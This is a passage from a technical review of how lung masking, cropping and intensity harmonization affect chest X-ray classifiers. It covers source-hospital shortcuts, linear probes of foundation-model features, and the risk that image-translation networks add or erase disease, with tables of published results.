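| Mass | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.802 |
| Nodule | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| Average of the five | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| No finding | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.791 |

The tight mask lowered performance by 0.008 on average, and the loose mask recovered most of that loss. These differences are about as large as the variation between splits, but the second network, a DenseNet-121, showed the same pattern. In both networks, the tight mask reduced performance most for pneumonia and hardly changed it for nodules and masses. Miao and colleagues attribute the loss to missing context around the roots of the lungs, at the pleura and at the lung's edge.

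They also report that the loose mask made ResNet-50 significantly better at recognising images with no finding. DenseNet-121 got slightly worse, dropping from 0.777 to 0.773, so the improvement may not hold for other networks.

The team split the dataset by image, not by patient, so radiographs of the same person could appear in both training and testing. It argues that the comparison between masks is still fair because all the networks used the same splits. But a full image shows more features that could identify a patient, such as the shoulders or an implanted device, so the overlap may have helped the full-image networks more. The study also has no external test. Some of the 0.008 lost by masking could come from removing shortcuts rather than signs of disease.

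### Masking and cropping compared at a second hospital

In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise 11 findings in MIMIC-CXR. They tested it internally on new images from the same Boston hospital and externally on 51,627 CheXpert images from Stanford. Their lung masks had a margin of 60 pixels on an image 1,024 pixels wide (about 6% of the width), so they weren't especially tight. They ran each experiment five times.

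They were mainly interested in race, which networks can predict from chest radiographs although radiologists can't see it. To measure how much a disease classifier encodes race, they froze the trained network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features.

| Input | Disease AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Disease AUC, CheXpert | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
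| Lung masking | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.630 | 0.566 |
| Lung cropping | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.641 | 0.593 |

Masking hardly changed the internal disease score but lowered the external one by 0.046, which nearly tripled the generalization gap, from 0.022 to 0.063. Runs with the same input varied by 0.005 or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Cropping lowered the external score by only 0.004. Sutariya and Petersen point out that cropping avoids the abrupt edges of a mask. They suggest that inpainting the removed area, or using networks designed to handle missing pixels, might improve masking.

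These results seem to contradict the COVID-19 and tuberculosis studies, where segmentation improved performance on outside images or at least did not reduce it. The training data probably explain much of the difference. In those studies, an image's source largely predicted its label, so masking the background removed strong shortcuts. In MIMIC-CXR, patients with and without each finding come from the same hospital, so masking had fewer source shortcuts to remove, but it still added the artificial edge and removed anatomy.

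The race scores also need to be interpreted with caution. Sutariya and Petersen take the lower scores on CheXpert as a sign that masked and cropped networks encode less about race, but the scores barely changed on MIMIC-CXR. The masked network also became worse at recognising disease on CheXpert, so its features may transfer less well to new images for any prediction task, not just race. Masking did not make diagnosis more even across racial groups either. The average difference in disease AUC between groups on CheXpert was 0.078 with full images, 0.079 with masking and 0.068 with cropping.

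Race is also a different property from the source hospital, and the study did not test whether a network could still identify the hospital. If a developer's positive and negative images come from the same hospitals, the study's disease scores favour cropping with a generous margin over masking. The developer would then have to handle any letters or cables left inside the crop separately.

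## Identifying the source hospital after masking and cropping

Most studies of masking and cropping report only how well a model detects disease, but Dack and Dai tested source identification. They took 100,000 frontal radiographs from each of four datasets (NIH ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest) and trained networks to identify which dataset an image came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

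The researchers first removed some easy clues to the source hospital. They saved all the images as 512 × 512 pixel JPEG files with the same compression setting, then shrank them to 224 × 224 for training. No patient appeared in both the training and the test images. The program also subtracted each image's mean pixel value and divided by the standard deviation, which cancels uniform differences in brightness or contrast.

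A public segmentation network outlined 14 structures in each radiograph. From these outlines, Dack and Dai made four versions of the images:

- The lung crop is the smallest rectangle containing both lungs, with a black patch over each top corner.
- The heart-and-lungs image keeps only the pixels of the lungs, the lung roots, the heart and the aorta.
- The organ map fills each of the 14 structures with a flat value, so no X-ray detail is left.
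- The outline image has only white lines, one pixel thick, around the structures.

They trained three networks on each version. AlexNet and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, while the vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The average F1 scores over the four datasets, in per cent, were:

| Image version | AlexNet | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
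|---|---|---|---|
| Lung crop, black corners | 97.82 | 99.28 | 95.43 |
| Heart and lungs only | 95.46 | 98.96 | 91.64 |
| Organ map | 85.49 | 86.59 | 68.37 |
| Outlines | 86.27 | 88.62 | 61.31 |

ResNet50 identified the source hospital from lung crops almost as well as the 2018 network of Zech and colleagues did from whole radiographs with all their markers. Blackening everything except the heart and lungs lowered its score by only another 0.32 points. Teixeira and colleagues had also found a strong source bias in segmented COVID-19 images, but Dack and Dai show it in large datasets that cover many of the same diseases.

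The transformer scored low on maps and outlines, but ResNet50 scored 27 points higher on the same outlines. A source identification score is only a minimum estimate of how much the images reveal about their source hospital, because a better network may find clues that a weaker one missed.

### What could carry the signal

Several properties of the images could reveal the dataset, and each version removes only some of them:

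| Possible carrier | Lung crop | Heart and lungs only | Organ map and outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and typed words | A few may remain | Only where they overlap the organs | No |
| Tubes, cables and implants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Texture and contrast | Yes | Yes | Only through segmentation errors |
| Earlier compression and resizing | Yes | Yes | Only through segmentation errors |
| Body position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
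| Patient mix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Segmentation errors | In the placing of the crop | In the edge of the mask | Yes |

Of the possible cues to the source hospital, letters on the radiograph are the easiest to dismiss. When Dack and Dai changed the size of the black patches to 50 and then 70 pixels, ResNet50 still scored 99.25% and 99.15% at identifying the hospital. Letters beside or below the lungs could remain in some crops, but hardly any would appear in the heart-and-lungs images.

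Dack and Dai attribute the high scores mainly to pixel intensity and texture. To test this, they shuffled patches of each image, which destroys the layout of the body but keeps the detail inside each patch. ResNet50 still scored 97.81% on lung crops and 96.13% on heart-and-lungs images. When they shuffled individual pixels instead, the scores fell to 62.52% and 57.81%. If every image gets a new random order, pixel shuffling preserves only the proportions of the different greys, so those proportions alone identify the dataset far more often than guessing would. Patterns among neighbouring pixels account for much of the remaining accuracy.

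This is consistent with subtracting the mean, which cancels a uniform shift in brightness but not a scanner's tone curve. The curve may brighten dark areas more than light ones. In the heart-and-lungs images, the subtraction doesn't fully cancel even a uniform shift, because the black surround stays at zero while the organs get brighter.

Fine texture is probably less important than the shuffling suggests. ResNet50 scored 97.35% on lung crops shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and 93.67% at 32 × 32. Images that small retain little of a scanner's noise or sharpening, so coarser properties, such as how grey the heart is relative to the lungs, must be enough to identify the hospital for most images. Bilinear interpolation, the method used to shrink the images, can retain some noise, so the test doesn't rule out a role for texture.

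Much of this signal plausibly comes from scanner differences. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), a radiology resident said the scanner was the main source of visual diversity in chest radiographs. According to the same study, PadChest records the manufacturer but not the processing algorithm, which can differ between devices from one manufacturer. Researchers therefore can't sort the images by algorithm to measure its effect.

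Saving all the images with the same JPEG setting doesn't rule out traces of earlier file handling, because the datasets arrived in different formats and sizes. The maintainers of a software library had converted PadChest from DICOM, and its images were smaller than the others. Resaving the images can't restore detail that an earlier conversion removed, and an enlarged image is blurrier than one that was originally large. Earlier handling can't be the whole explanation, though, because PadChest was the easiest dataset for ResNet50 to recognise in all four versions, including the maps and outlines, where blur isn't visible.

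Body position and framing probably also help identify the source hospital. The left lung filled 16.8% of the average PadChest image but 12.2% of the average CheXpert image. If these areas are normally distributed with the reported spreads, left-lung area alone would separate the two datasets with an AUC of about 0.79.

Dack and Dai suggest that such differences in area explain the scores on maps and outlines, but their figures only partly support this. MIMIC-CXR and NIH differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations in each of the four areas listed (background, left lung, right lung and diaphragm). Yet ResNet50 recognised the maps from these two datasets with F1 scores of 82.57% and 84.90%, so it must have used more than area, such as the shapes of the structures, their positions or the mistakes in their outlines.

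Those mistakes seriously complicate the results because the segmentation network drew its outlines on the original radiographs, with all their texture and contrast. If it tends to cut off the bottom of the lungs in one hospital's images, a classifier can identify the scanner from the outline, even though the outline contains no grey levels. Dack and Dai report no comparison with hand-drawn outlines, so we can't assume that their map and outline scores measure anatomy alone.

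The patients differ as well. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, report that 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR are portable AP films. Only 4.7% of the PadChest images that DeGrave and colleagues used were AP. Intensive care patients also have more tubes and cables over the chest, and a lung mask leaves many of these in place. Rafferty and Rajan trained a nearly perfect source classifier on PA images alone, so differences in view can help identify the source but aren't necessary.

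Networks can also detect age and sex. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs without disease labels. A simple classifier using its output for CheXpert images predicted age with a rounded AUC of 0.90, race with 0.78 and sex with 1.00. A network could therefore identify a dataset partly by its older patients or higher share of men, whatever scanner the hospital used.

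The design therefore rules out memorised patients, unequal numbers of images and differences in the final file format, and it makes lettering an unlikely explanation. The remaining possible explanations are texture, tone curves, earlier processing, position, patient mix and segmentation errors. Random changes to intensity and sharpness during training did little to hide these differences. With 13 such changes, ResNet50 scored about 98.3% on crops, and adding MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, lowered this only to 95.96%.

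Each of these four datasets comes from one hospital, so the hospital's scanners and the publisher's file handling always occur together. A network that identifies the dataset may be recognising either one. Separating their effects requires images from several hospitals that were processed the same way before publication.

### From an identifiable source to a biased diagnosis

It is tempting to conclude that a disease classifier trained on these images must rely on the hospital. That conclusion needs more than a high source identification score. The argument has four steps:

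1. The image contains information about its source.
2. A network trained to find disease keeps that information in its features, the numbers that its last layer turns into a score.
3. The source predicts the disease label in the training data, so using it lowers the loss.
4. The last layer uses the information, so the disease score would change if the traces of the source changed and the patient's disease did not.

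Dack and Dai provide strong evidence that the images contain information about their source, at least for their four datasets. A network identified the source of new patients' images far more often than chance, which is enough to support this claim.

They did not train a disease classifier, so they provide no evidence about what information one would keep or use. Their networks learned features for identifying the dataset. A network trained to detect pneumonia might discard some of the same information, since its loss rewards keeping only what helps predict the label. In the balanced cohort of Zech and colleagues, for example, pneumonia rates were equal across hospitals, so knowing the hospital did not help.

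To test whether the features contain information about the source hospital, researchers can freeze the network and train a new last layer to predict the hospital, as Sutariya and Petersen did for race. This layer is called a linear probe because it only weights and adds up the existing features. To test whether the disease prediction uses that information, researchers have to change or remove it and check whether the disease score changes.

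### What the features of foundation models reveal

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network that someone else trained on a large image collection. They keep it frozen and train only a small classifier on its features. If those features reveal the source hospital, every classifier built on them can use that information.

Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, tested a small network trained in a similar way. It learned from NIH and CheXpert images without disease labels, by matching altered copies of the same radiograph. A linear probe trained on the network's features from 7,000 images per dataset distinguished NIH from CheXpert with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

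The probe was also nearly perfect when the network had been trained only on everyday photographs. Training on X-rays therefore didn't create the source signal, since general-purpose features already capture the difference between the two datasets. As in Dack and Dai's study, though, the probe distinguished datasets, which also differ in how their files were handled.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, come closer to testing hospitals. They used 20,000 radiographs of 13,721 patients from ReXGradient-160K, a single dataset that covers 79 sites in three US health systems. They computed features with 18 public models and trained linear classifiers to predict the scanner's manufacturer and the institution. The average accuracies were:

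| What the classifier had to name | Accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (15 options) | 85.7% | 31.9% |
| Institution (37 options) | 46.6% | 20.3% |

The features clearly contain information about the institution, even within one dataset. But 46.6% is far below the near-perfect scores for naming a public dataset. Part of the difference must come from the task, which has 37 options, some of which presumably have few images. Hospitals in one health system may also share equipment and protocols. Much of what identifies a public dataset may also come from how its publisher prepared the files, but we can't tell how much from these results.

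The average may understate what a specialised model reveals, because most of the 18 models were trained on photographs, tissue slides or other images, and only a few on chest radiographs. However, the classifiers used whole radiographs, so letters and typed words could have helped. The manufacturer could also explain part of the institution result. If one hospital owns most of the machines of a rare brand, recognising the brand nearly identifies the hospital. Testing masked radiographs from hospitals with the same brand of scanner would be more informative.

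Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared which radiographs each model places close together. An image's nearest neighbours often differ between two models, and the amount of difference varies from image to image. The source dataset alone explained 48% of this variation, compared with 10% for the 14 disease findings. This suggests that the source strongly influences how these models arrange radiographs, although it measures agreement between models rather than how well the source can be identified from any one of them.

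Source labels also need checking. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) could predict from frozen features which folder of the public OpenI collection an image came from. OpenI doesn't record the hospital, and the team declined to treat the folders as hospitals. A folder may reflect how someone organised the files.

### Whether the prediction uses the source

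Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, explained why a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Their study concerned race and sex, but the same reasoning applies to hospitals. Suppose a network has just two features, haziness in the lungs and sharpness of the image, and its disease layer gives haziness a weight of 1 and sharpness a weight of 0. A probe for the hospital can reverse these weights and identify the hospital perfectly from a feature that doesn't affect the diagnosis.

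A probe that fails to identify the hospital is more informative than one that succeeds. If a classifier's disease score differs between hospitals for otherwise similar patients, the weights that produce the score already work as a crude hospital probe, and a probe trained to identify the hospital should do at least as well. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the score depends on the hospital, and compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity.

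In experiments on CheXpert, a probe on the features of a disease classifier predicted race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. It did almost as well on the features of a network trained only on photographs, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, and reached 0.67 to 0.75 on those of a network with random weights. Any probe for the hospital needs the same comparison, because its accuracy may reflect the images more than what the disease classifier learned.

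*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes a way to look for use directly. It compares the weights *w* of the disease layer with the weights *v* of a probe for the scanner:

alignment = (*w* · *v*) / (|*w*| |*v*|)

The value is 0 if the two sets of weights point in unrelated directions and 1 if they point in the same direction. Before the comparison, the method discards directions in which the features hardly vary.

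The researchers tested a network that recognises which part of the fetus an ultrasound image shows. Probes on the network's features identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.914 and the hospital with an AUC of 0.770, but the weights for the body parts were barely aligned with those for the scanner. The researchers then skewed the training data so that, for example, 700 of 1,000 thigh bone images came from one scanner. The alignment rose, although the network recognised the body parts about as well as before. With equal numbers of images from each scanner, the alignment stayed near zero.

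This is a useful check, but a low alignment doesn't guarantee that the scanner has no influence, because features often vary together. In the two-feature example, if sharper images also raise the network's measure of lung haziness, the disease score will depend on sharpness even though sharpness has a weight of 0. The method has also not yet been shown to work for hospitals and chest radiographs.

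Kim and colleagues measured use in chest radiographs by removing information from the features. They worked with 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images, 24 patient characteristics, 10 findings and six foundation models. For each characteristic, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the features from it, subtracted the predicted part and retrained the disease classifier on the remainder. The drop in AUC measures how much the classifier had depended on the characteristic:

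| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Average drop in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The characteristic easiest to read from the features had almost no effect on the predictions. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding predicted the drops much better, explaining about half of their variation. Some reliance on these characteristics is legitimate. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid in the lungs, so a classifier that relies on it may be recognising real disease.

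The method removes only the information that a linear regression can capture. A small neural network could still predict sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91) from the remaining features. A developer who retrains the whole foundation model, as many do, might therefore get a classifier that uses information that a linear layer couldn't.

All the images came from one Boston hospital, so hospital was not among the 24 characteristics. If the pattern holds for hospitals, differences in their disease rates should matter more than how easily a network can identify the source. The average association between sex and a finding corresponded to an odds ratio of about 1.1. In the data that Zech and colleagues pooled in 2018, the odds of a pneumonia label were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. Training on such data strongly rewards a classifier for using whatever source information remains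 after masking, and Dack and Dai's scores suggest that plenty remains.

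## Evening out contrast and sharpness across scanners and vendors

Masking and cropping don't change the grey levels inside the lungs, and Dack and Dai attributed most of the remaining source signal to those grey levels and their texture. Harmonization adjusts them directly so that images from different scanners have similar brightness, contrast and sharpness. But pneumonia changes local contrast and texture too, so harmonization can also reduce the differences between patients with and without pneumonia.

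### Why the same chest looks different on two machines

The differences begin at the detector. In computed radiography (CR), a separate reader scans the exposed plate, while in digital radiography (DR) the detector produces the image directly. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) notes that DR images usually have better quality at the same dose. Mobile machines have less power than fixed ones, so their images tend to be noisier.

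Exposure settings also affect contrast. A higher tube voltage gives the X-rays more energy, so more of them pass through bone and the contrast between bone and soft tissue falls. Some X-rays scatter off tissue and hit the detector in the wrong place, which makes the image hazy and softens its edges. A grid in front of the detector absorbs many of these scattered rays, but not every examination uses one.

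Each vendor's software applies its own sharpening and tone curve. CT values follow a calibrated scale, but *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that X-ray images have no such standard. Radiologists also often adjust the displayed range of values by hand. The same grey can therefore represent different tissue densities at two hospitals.

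### Shortcut detectives

In a 2023 study in *Scientific Reports*, Zhang and colleagues trained networks they call shortcut detectives on altered normal radiographs, then applied them to COVIDx. The networks are meant to find differences in contrast and sharpness in a dataset before anyone trains a disease classifier on it.

Each detective first had to pass two tests on the well-matched COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health. It should fail to tell the classes apart on the unaltered images, because otherwise it might be reacting to the disease. It should separate them perfectly after the team altered the contrast or sharpness of one class. All five network designs the team tried passed both tests. The first three rows below cover all five designs, and the others give the results for DenseNet-121.

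| Images | AUC, sharpness detective | AUC, contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford, unaltered | 0.49–0.56 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Henry Ford, positives altered | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Henry Ford, negatives altered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real and synthetic normal images | 0.37 | 0.05 |

An AUC of 0 means perfect separation in the reverse direction, because the altered images now carry the negative label.

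COVID-19 makes the lungs hazier, so a contrast detector could in principle reach 0.81 on COVIDx by reacting to sick lungs. But in the first test, the DenseNet detector scored only 0.48 on the Henry Ford dataset, which contained thousands of COVID-19 images. The sharpness test was less conclusive because DenseNet scored 0.56, slightly but clearly above chance. Either the two classes differed a little in sharpness or the disease affected the detector, but neither would explain a score of 0.84.

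Scanners may not fully explain the COVIDx result. Zhang and colleagues converted the hospital collections from DICOM themselves, using the default display settings, whereas COVIDx consisted of image files that others had prepared. Scores near 0.5 are less conclusive than high ones. The second test used images altered by the same procedure as the training images, so a detector that passed it could still miss a difference in noise or an unusual tone curve.

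### What z-scoring removes

The simplest harmonization methods rescale the greys. Min–max scaling stretches them until the darkest and brightest values match those of a reference. A bright lead letter would distort the range, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Homogenization of multi-institutional chest x-ray images in various data transformation schemes*, take the 2nd and 98th percentiles as the ends. Z-score scaling uses the image's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* instead:

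*x*′ = (*x* − *μ*) × *σ*ref/*σ* + *μ*ref

Setting the reference mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 gives *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*. If a second scanner turns every grey value *x* into *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, the mean *μ* becomes *aμ* + *b* and the standard deviation *σ* becomes *aσ*. Both *a* and *b* cancel, so the *z* values don't change.

Correcting brightness and contrast does not remove blur. For example, suppose three scanners image the same row of six pixels across the edge of a rib. Scanner B doubles scanner A's grey values and adds 10. Scanner C matches A's brightness but replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels where a neighbour is missing.

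| Scanner | Greys | Mean | Standard deviation | After z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 3 | −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 14, 14, 14, 26, 26, 26 | 20 | 6 | −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 5 | 2.52 | −1.19, −1.19, −0.40, 0.40, 1.19, 1.19 |

After z-scoring, A and B are identical, but C still has a softer edge. The step between the two middle pixels is 2.00 for A and 0.79 for C. A filter that responds to steep edges could still separate C from the other two.

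*Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model* reports that z-scoring consistently beats simple scaling on outside data, although it works best when grey levels follow a bell curve, which they often don't. In Kim and colleagues' tuberculosis study, however, z-scoring had a slightly higher average F1 score at other hospitals, but min–max scaling generally did better on measures that don't depend on a threshold.

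### Histogram matching and CLAHE

A curved tone response needs a curved correction. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of pixels in an image with a grey of *v* or less, and *F*ref the same function for a reference image. Histogram matching replaces each grey *v* with

*g*(*v*) = *F*ref⁻¹(*F*(*v*))

Histogram matching gives the darkest 10% of pixels the greys of the darkest 10% in the reference, and so on up to the brightest. Histogram equalization is the special case in which the reference contains every grey equally often. Both methods remove the effect of any tone curve that keeps the greys in order, except for errors from rounding and clipping.

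Matching can also hide signs of disease. If pneumonia whitens a large part of both lungs, the image has fewer dark pixels than usual, and matching darkens some of the affected tissue to restore the expected share. Blur also remains a problem, because a curve that changed scanner C's grey values from 4 to 2 and from 6 to 8 would restore this one edge but also change all other tissue with those values.

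Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE) works locally:

1. The program divides the image into tiles and counts the greys in each.
2. It cuts off any count above a set limit and spreads the excess evenly over all greys.
3. It computes an equalization curve for each tile from the clipped counts.
4. For each pixel, it blends the curves of the nearest tiles, so that no borders appear between them.

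The contrast limit in CLAHE keeps each tile's brightness curve from becoming too steep in nearly uniform areas, where it would mostly amplify noise. Because each tile has its own curve, CLAHE can make a faint local finding more visible, but it can also reduce a real difference in brightness between the two lungs.

Shin and colleagues compared equalization and CLAHE with unsharp masking, which adds an image's fine detail back to it: *I*′ = *I* + *k*(*I* − blurred *I*). They trained each classifier to separate normal from abnormal lungs using images from one DR system in Vietnam, after cropping to the lungs, and repeated the training ten times. They also tested a combined pipeline, which stretches the histogram and then randomly varies contrast, sharpness and noise during training. The average AUCs were:

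| Test images | No processing | Equalization | CLAHE | Unsharp masking | Combined pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, DR (internal) | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| Indonesia, DR | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.914 | 0.948 |
| Indonesia, CR, first hospital | 0.899 | 0.933 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.945 |
| Indonesia, CR, second hospital | 0.658 | 0.917 | 0.705 | 0.544 | 0.944 |
| Indonesia, mobile CR | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.949 |
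| CheXpert | 0.822 | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.832 |

The internal scores barely differ, so a developer could not have used them to predict the drop in performance at the second CR hospital. Equalization recovered most of that loss, which suggests that the tone curve was the main problem. CLAHE helped little, and unsharp masking made performance worse. Unsharp masking applies the same filter to every image, so it doesn't make a blurred image and a sharp one more alike.

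Equalization was no better than no processing on CheXpert and the mobile images. Shin and colleagues fed the networks raw DICOM values from the Vietnamese and Indonesian hospitals, without the display settings that viewing software would apply, which may have exaggerated the differences between the hospitals' machines.

The combined pipeline had the highest AUC on every dataset, but the other classifiers trained only with rotated and flipped copies, so its advantage could come from the random changes, the histogram step or both. Unlike harmonization, the random changes leave differences in contrast and sharpness in the images and train the classifier to tolerate them.

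### Learning one tone curve per image

Lu and colleagues let a small network choose the tone curve. It reads the image and outputs a few numbers *α* between −1 and 1, which the program applies one after another to greys between 0 and 1:

*I*ₙ = *I*ₙ₋₁ + *α*ₙ *I*ₙ₋₁(1 − *I*ₙ₋₁)

Black and white stay fixed, and the greys in between move up or down. With *α* = 0.4, for example, a grey of 0.5 becomes 0.6. The same curve applies to the whole image, so the network can't add anything at a particular spot.

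To train the curve network, the team first trained a disease classifier on images from a reference scanner and froze it. The network then learned to adjust images from another scanner so that the classifier gave the right diagnosis, while a second penalty kept their appearance close to the reference. On mammograms from one unfamiliar scanner, the AUC for breast density rose from 0.52 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 using the scanner's own display settings. On a second scanner, whose images looked much like the reference, the AUC stayed at 0.90.

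The chest test used pneumonia images from two scanner groups, which the researchers told apart by pixel spacing. Precision on the unfamiliar group rose from 55.3% to 71.0%, while recall fell from 97.0% to 73.3%. The classifier therefore missed more pneumonia cases, but it also stopped labeling most healthy patients as sick. The test set had 100 positive and 100 negative images, so false alarms fell from about 78 to 30 and accuracy rose from about 59% to 72%, close to the 75% on the reference scanner. Raising the original classifier's operating threshold could have produced some of this gain instead.

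The method also needs labelled images from the new scanner, 800 of them in the pneumonia test. A hospital with that many could retrain the classifier instead. The result is evidence that tone curves are a cause of failure, but it gives little indication of accuracy at a hospital that has supplied no data.

### Normalizing each frequency band

Kim and colleagues addressed sharpness by adjusting coarse and fine detail separately. Their method splits the image into bands of detail, called a Laplacian pyramid. It blurs the image, halves its size, enlarges the result again and subtracts it from the original, which leaves only the finest detail. It repeats these steps on each smaller image to get the next band, until a 512 × 512 image has shrunk to 16 × 16. Adding the bands together restores the original.

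Before the bands go back together, the program adjusts each band *L*ₖ to the average mean and standard deviation of that band in the reference hospital's images:

*L*′ₖ = (*L*ₖ − *μ*ₖ) × *σ*ₖ,ref/*σ*ₖ + *μ*ₖ,ref

A blurred image has weak fine bands, so this step strengthens them. The program rebuilds the image and repeats the procedure 50 times. In one version, it calculates the means and standard deviations only from the lungs but still adjusts every pixel.

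The team trained tuberculosis classifiers on 1,912 images from one hospital and tested them at six other sites, five of which used CR instead of the training hospital's DR. For every method, they kept the threshold that worked best on the training hospital's test images.

| Method | F1, training hospital | Average F1, six other sites | Average recall, six other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max scaling | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
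| Z-scoring | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Z-scoring, lung statistics | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Frequency bands | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Frequency bands, lung statistics | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Z-scored images from the other sites still looked coarser than the reference, and texture measurements confirmed the difference. Adjusting the bands removed most of it, as the six-pixel example predicts.

The team balanced the test sets, so a program that called every patient positive would have an F1 score of 0.67, and 0.72 is only a little better. With z-scoring, the errors were mostly missed cases, which suggests that the classifier's outputs at the new sites were too low for the old threshold. A new threshold might have caught some of those cases. But the band method also came closest to the training hospital's ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so it must have improved the ranking of patients.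 Each site had between 26 and 136 tuberculosis images, so the results at any one site are uncertain.

Strengthening a weak band can't restore detail that the scanner never recorded, and it amplifies noise along with anatomy. A noisy, blurred image can have the same standard deviation in its finest band as a sharp, clean one, and the method would then leave both unchanged.

### Redrawing an image in another style

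A style network learns the whole conversion from examples. One such network, the CycleGAN that DeGrave and colleagues used to study COVID-19 datasets, doesn't need paired images of the same patient from two scanners. Kim and colleagues tried a version that learns from a single image from the new site. Training took two days, and the results varied considerably with the image they chose.

Simulation can supply the missing image pairs. *Virtual Imaging-Guided Harmonization of Chest X-rays Using a Generative Adversarial Neural Network* (Zarei, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) used a program that simulates X-ray imaging to produce all the training images. The network learned to convert a processed radiograph into a noise-free, unprocessed one. On scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient, the variability of chest-specific quality measures fell from 0.255 to 0.026.

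Training and testing a classifier on the redrawn versions of NIH images improved its accuracy. The gains were consistent for findings in the pleura and the heart but mixed for findings that depend on fine texture, possibly because removing noise also removes faint patterns in the lung.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Neighborhood-Consistent Binary Transformation for Domain-Invariant Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, discard the original greys before redrawing. Their program compares each pixel *p* with every other pixel *q* in a 15 × 15 window:

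*B*(*p*, *q*) = 1 if *I*(*p*) > *I*(*q*), and 0 otherwise

Each pixel becomes a list of 224 ones and zeros. Any tone curve that preserves the order of the greys leaves this list unchanged. A U-Net trained on NIH images then turns the lists back into a radiograph, so that every image ends up in roughly the NIH style. The team put this step in front of CheXzero, a model that learns from radiographs and their written reports, trained it on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on four other collections:

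| Test collection | AUC, original images | AUC, redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| ZhangLab | 0.875 | 0.950 |
| RSNA | 0.948 | 0.972 |
| CheXpert | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.654 | 0.714 |

On the ZhangLab images, redrawing without the comparison step reached only 0.880, so most of the gain there came from discarding the grey values. The RSNA result is a weaker test of an unfamiliar style, because those images come from the same NIH archive that supplied the target style. The comparisons also don't cancel every difference between images, because edge sharpening can change which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter, and in a uniform area the result depends on noise.

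### How harmonization can add or erase disease

When a judging network compares whole collections of images, training favours any change that makes the collections more alike, including a change in how many patients look sick. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) demonstrated this on simulated brain MRI by training CycleGANs to convert one type of scan into another. Half of the original scans always showed a tumour, while the share in the target collection varied from 0% to 100% in eleven steps.

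The team then converted 300 new scans and used a separate classifier to detect tumours in them. The classifier found tumours more often when the target collection contained more of them. The network removed tumours from sick patients' scans when the target collection had none, and added them to healthy patients' scans when every target image had one. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the trend across the eleven networks and the visible tumours in the example images make the effect clear.

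CycleGAN's penalty for failing to recover the original doesn't prevent this, because the network can hide the information it needs for recovery in the redrawn image. Cohen and colleagues advise against using such images for diagnosis, but don't object to them as extra training data. A hospital that redraws every new radiograph before classifying it is using the redrawn images for diagnosis. A network trained to convert intensive care films to the style of an outpatient clinic might remove some of the haze from the lungs.

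Restricting the network to one tone curve reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Lu and colleagues had no training images of the least and most dense breasts from one scanner. Their network made some of the darkest images too bright and some of the brightest too dark, shifting both towards the densities in its training images.

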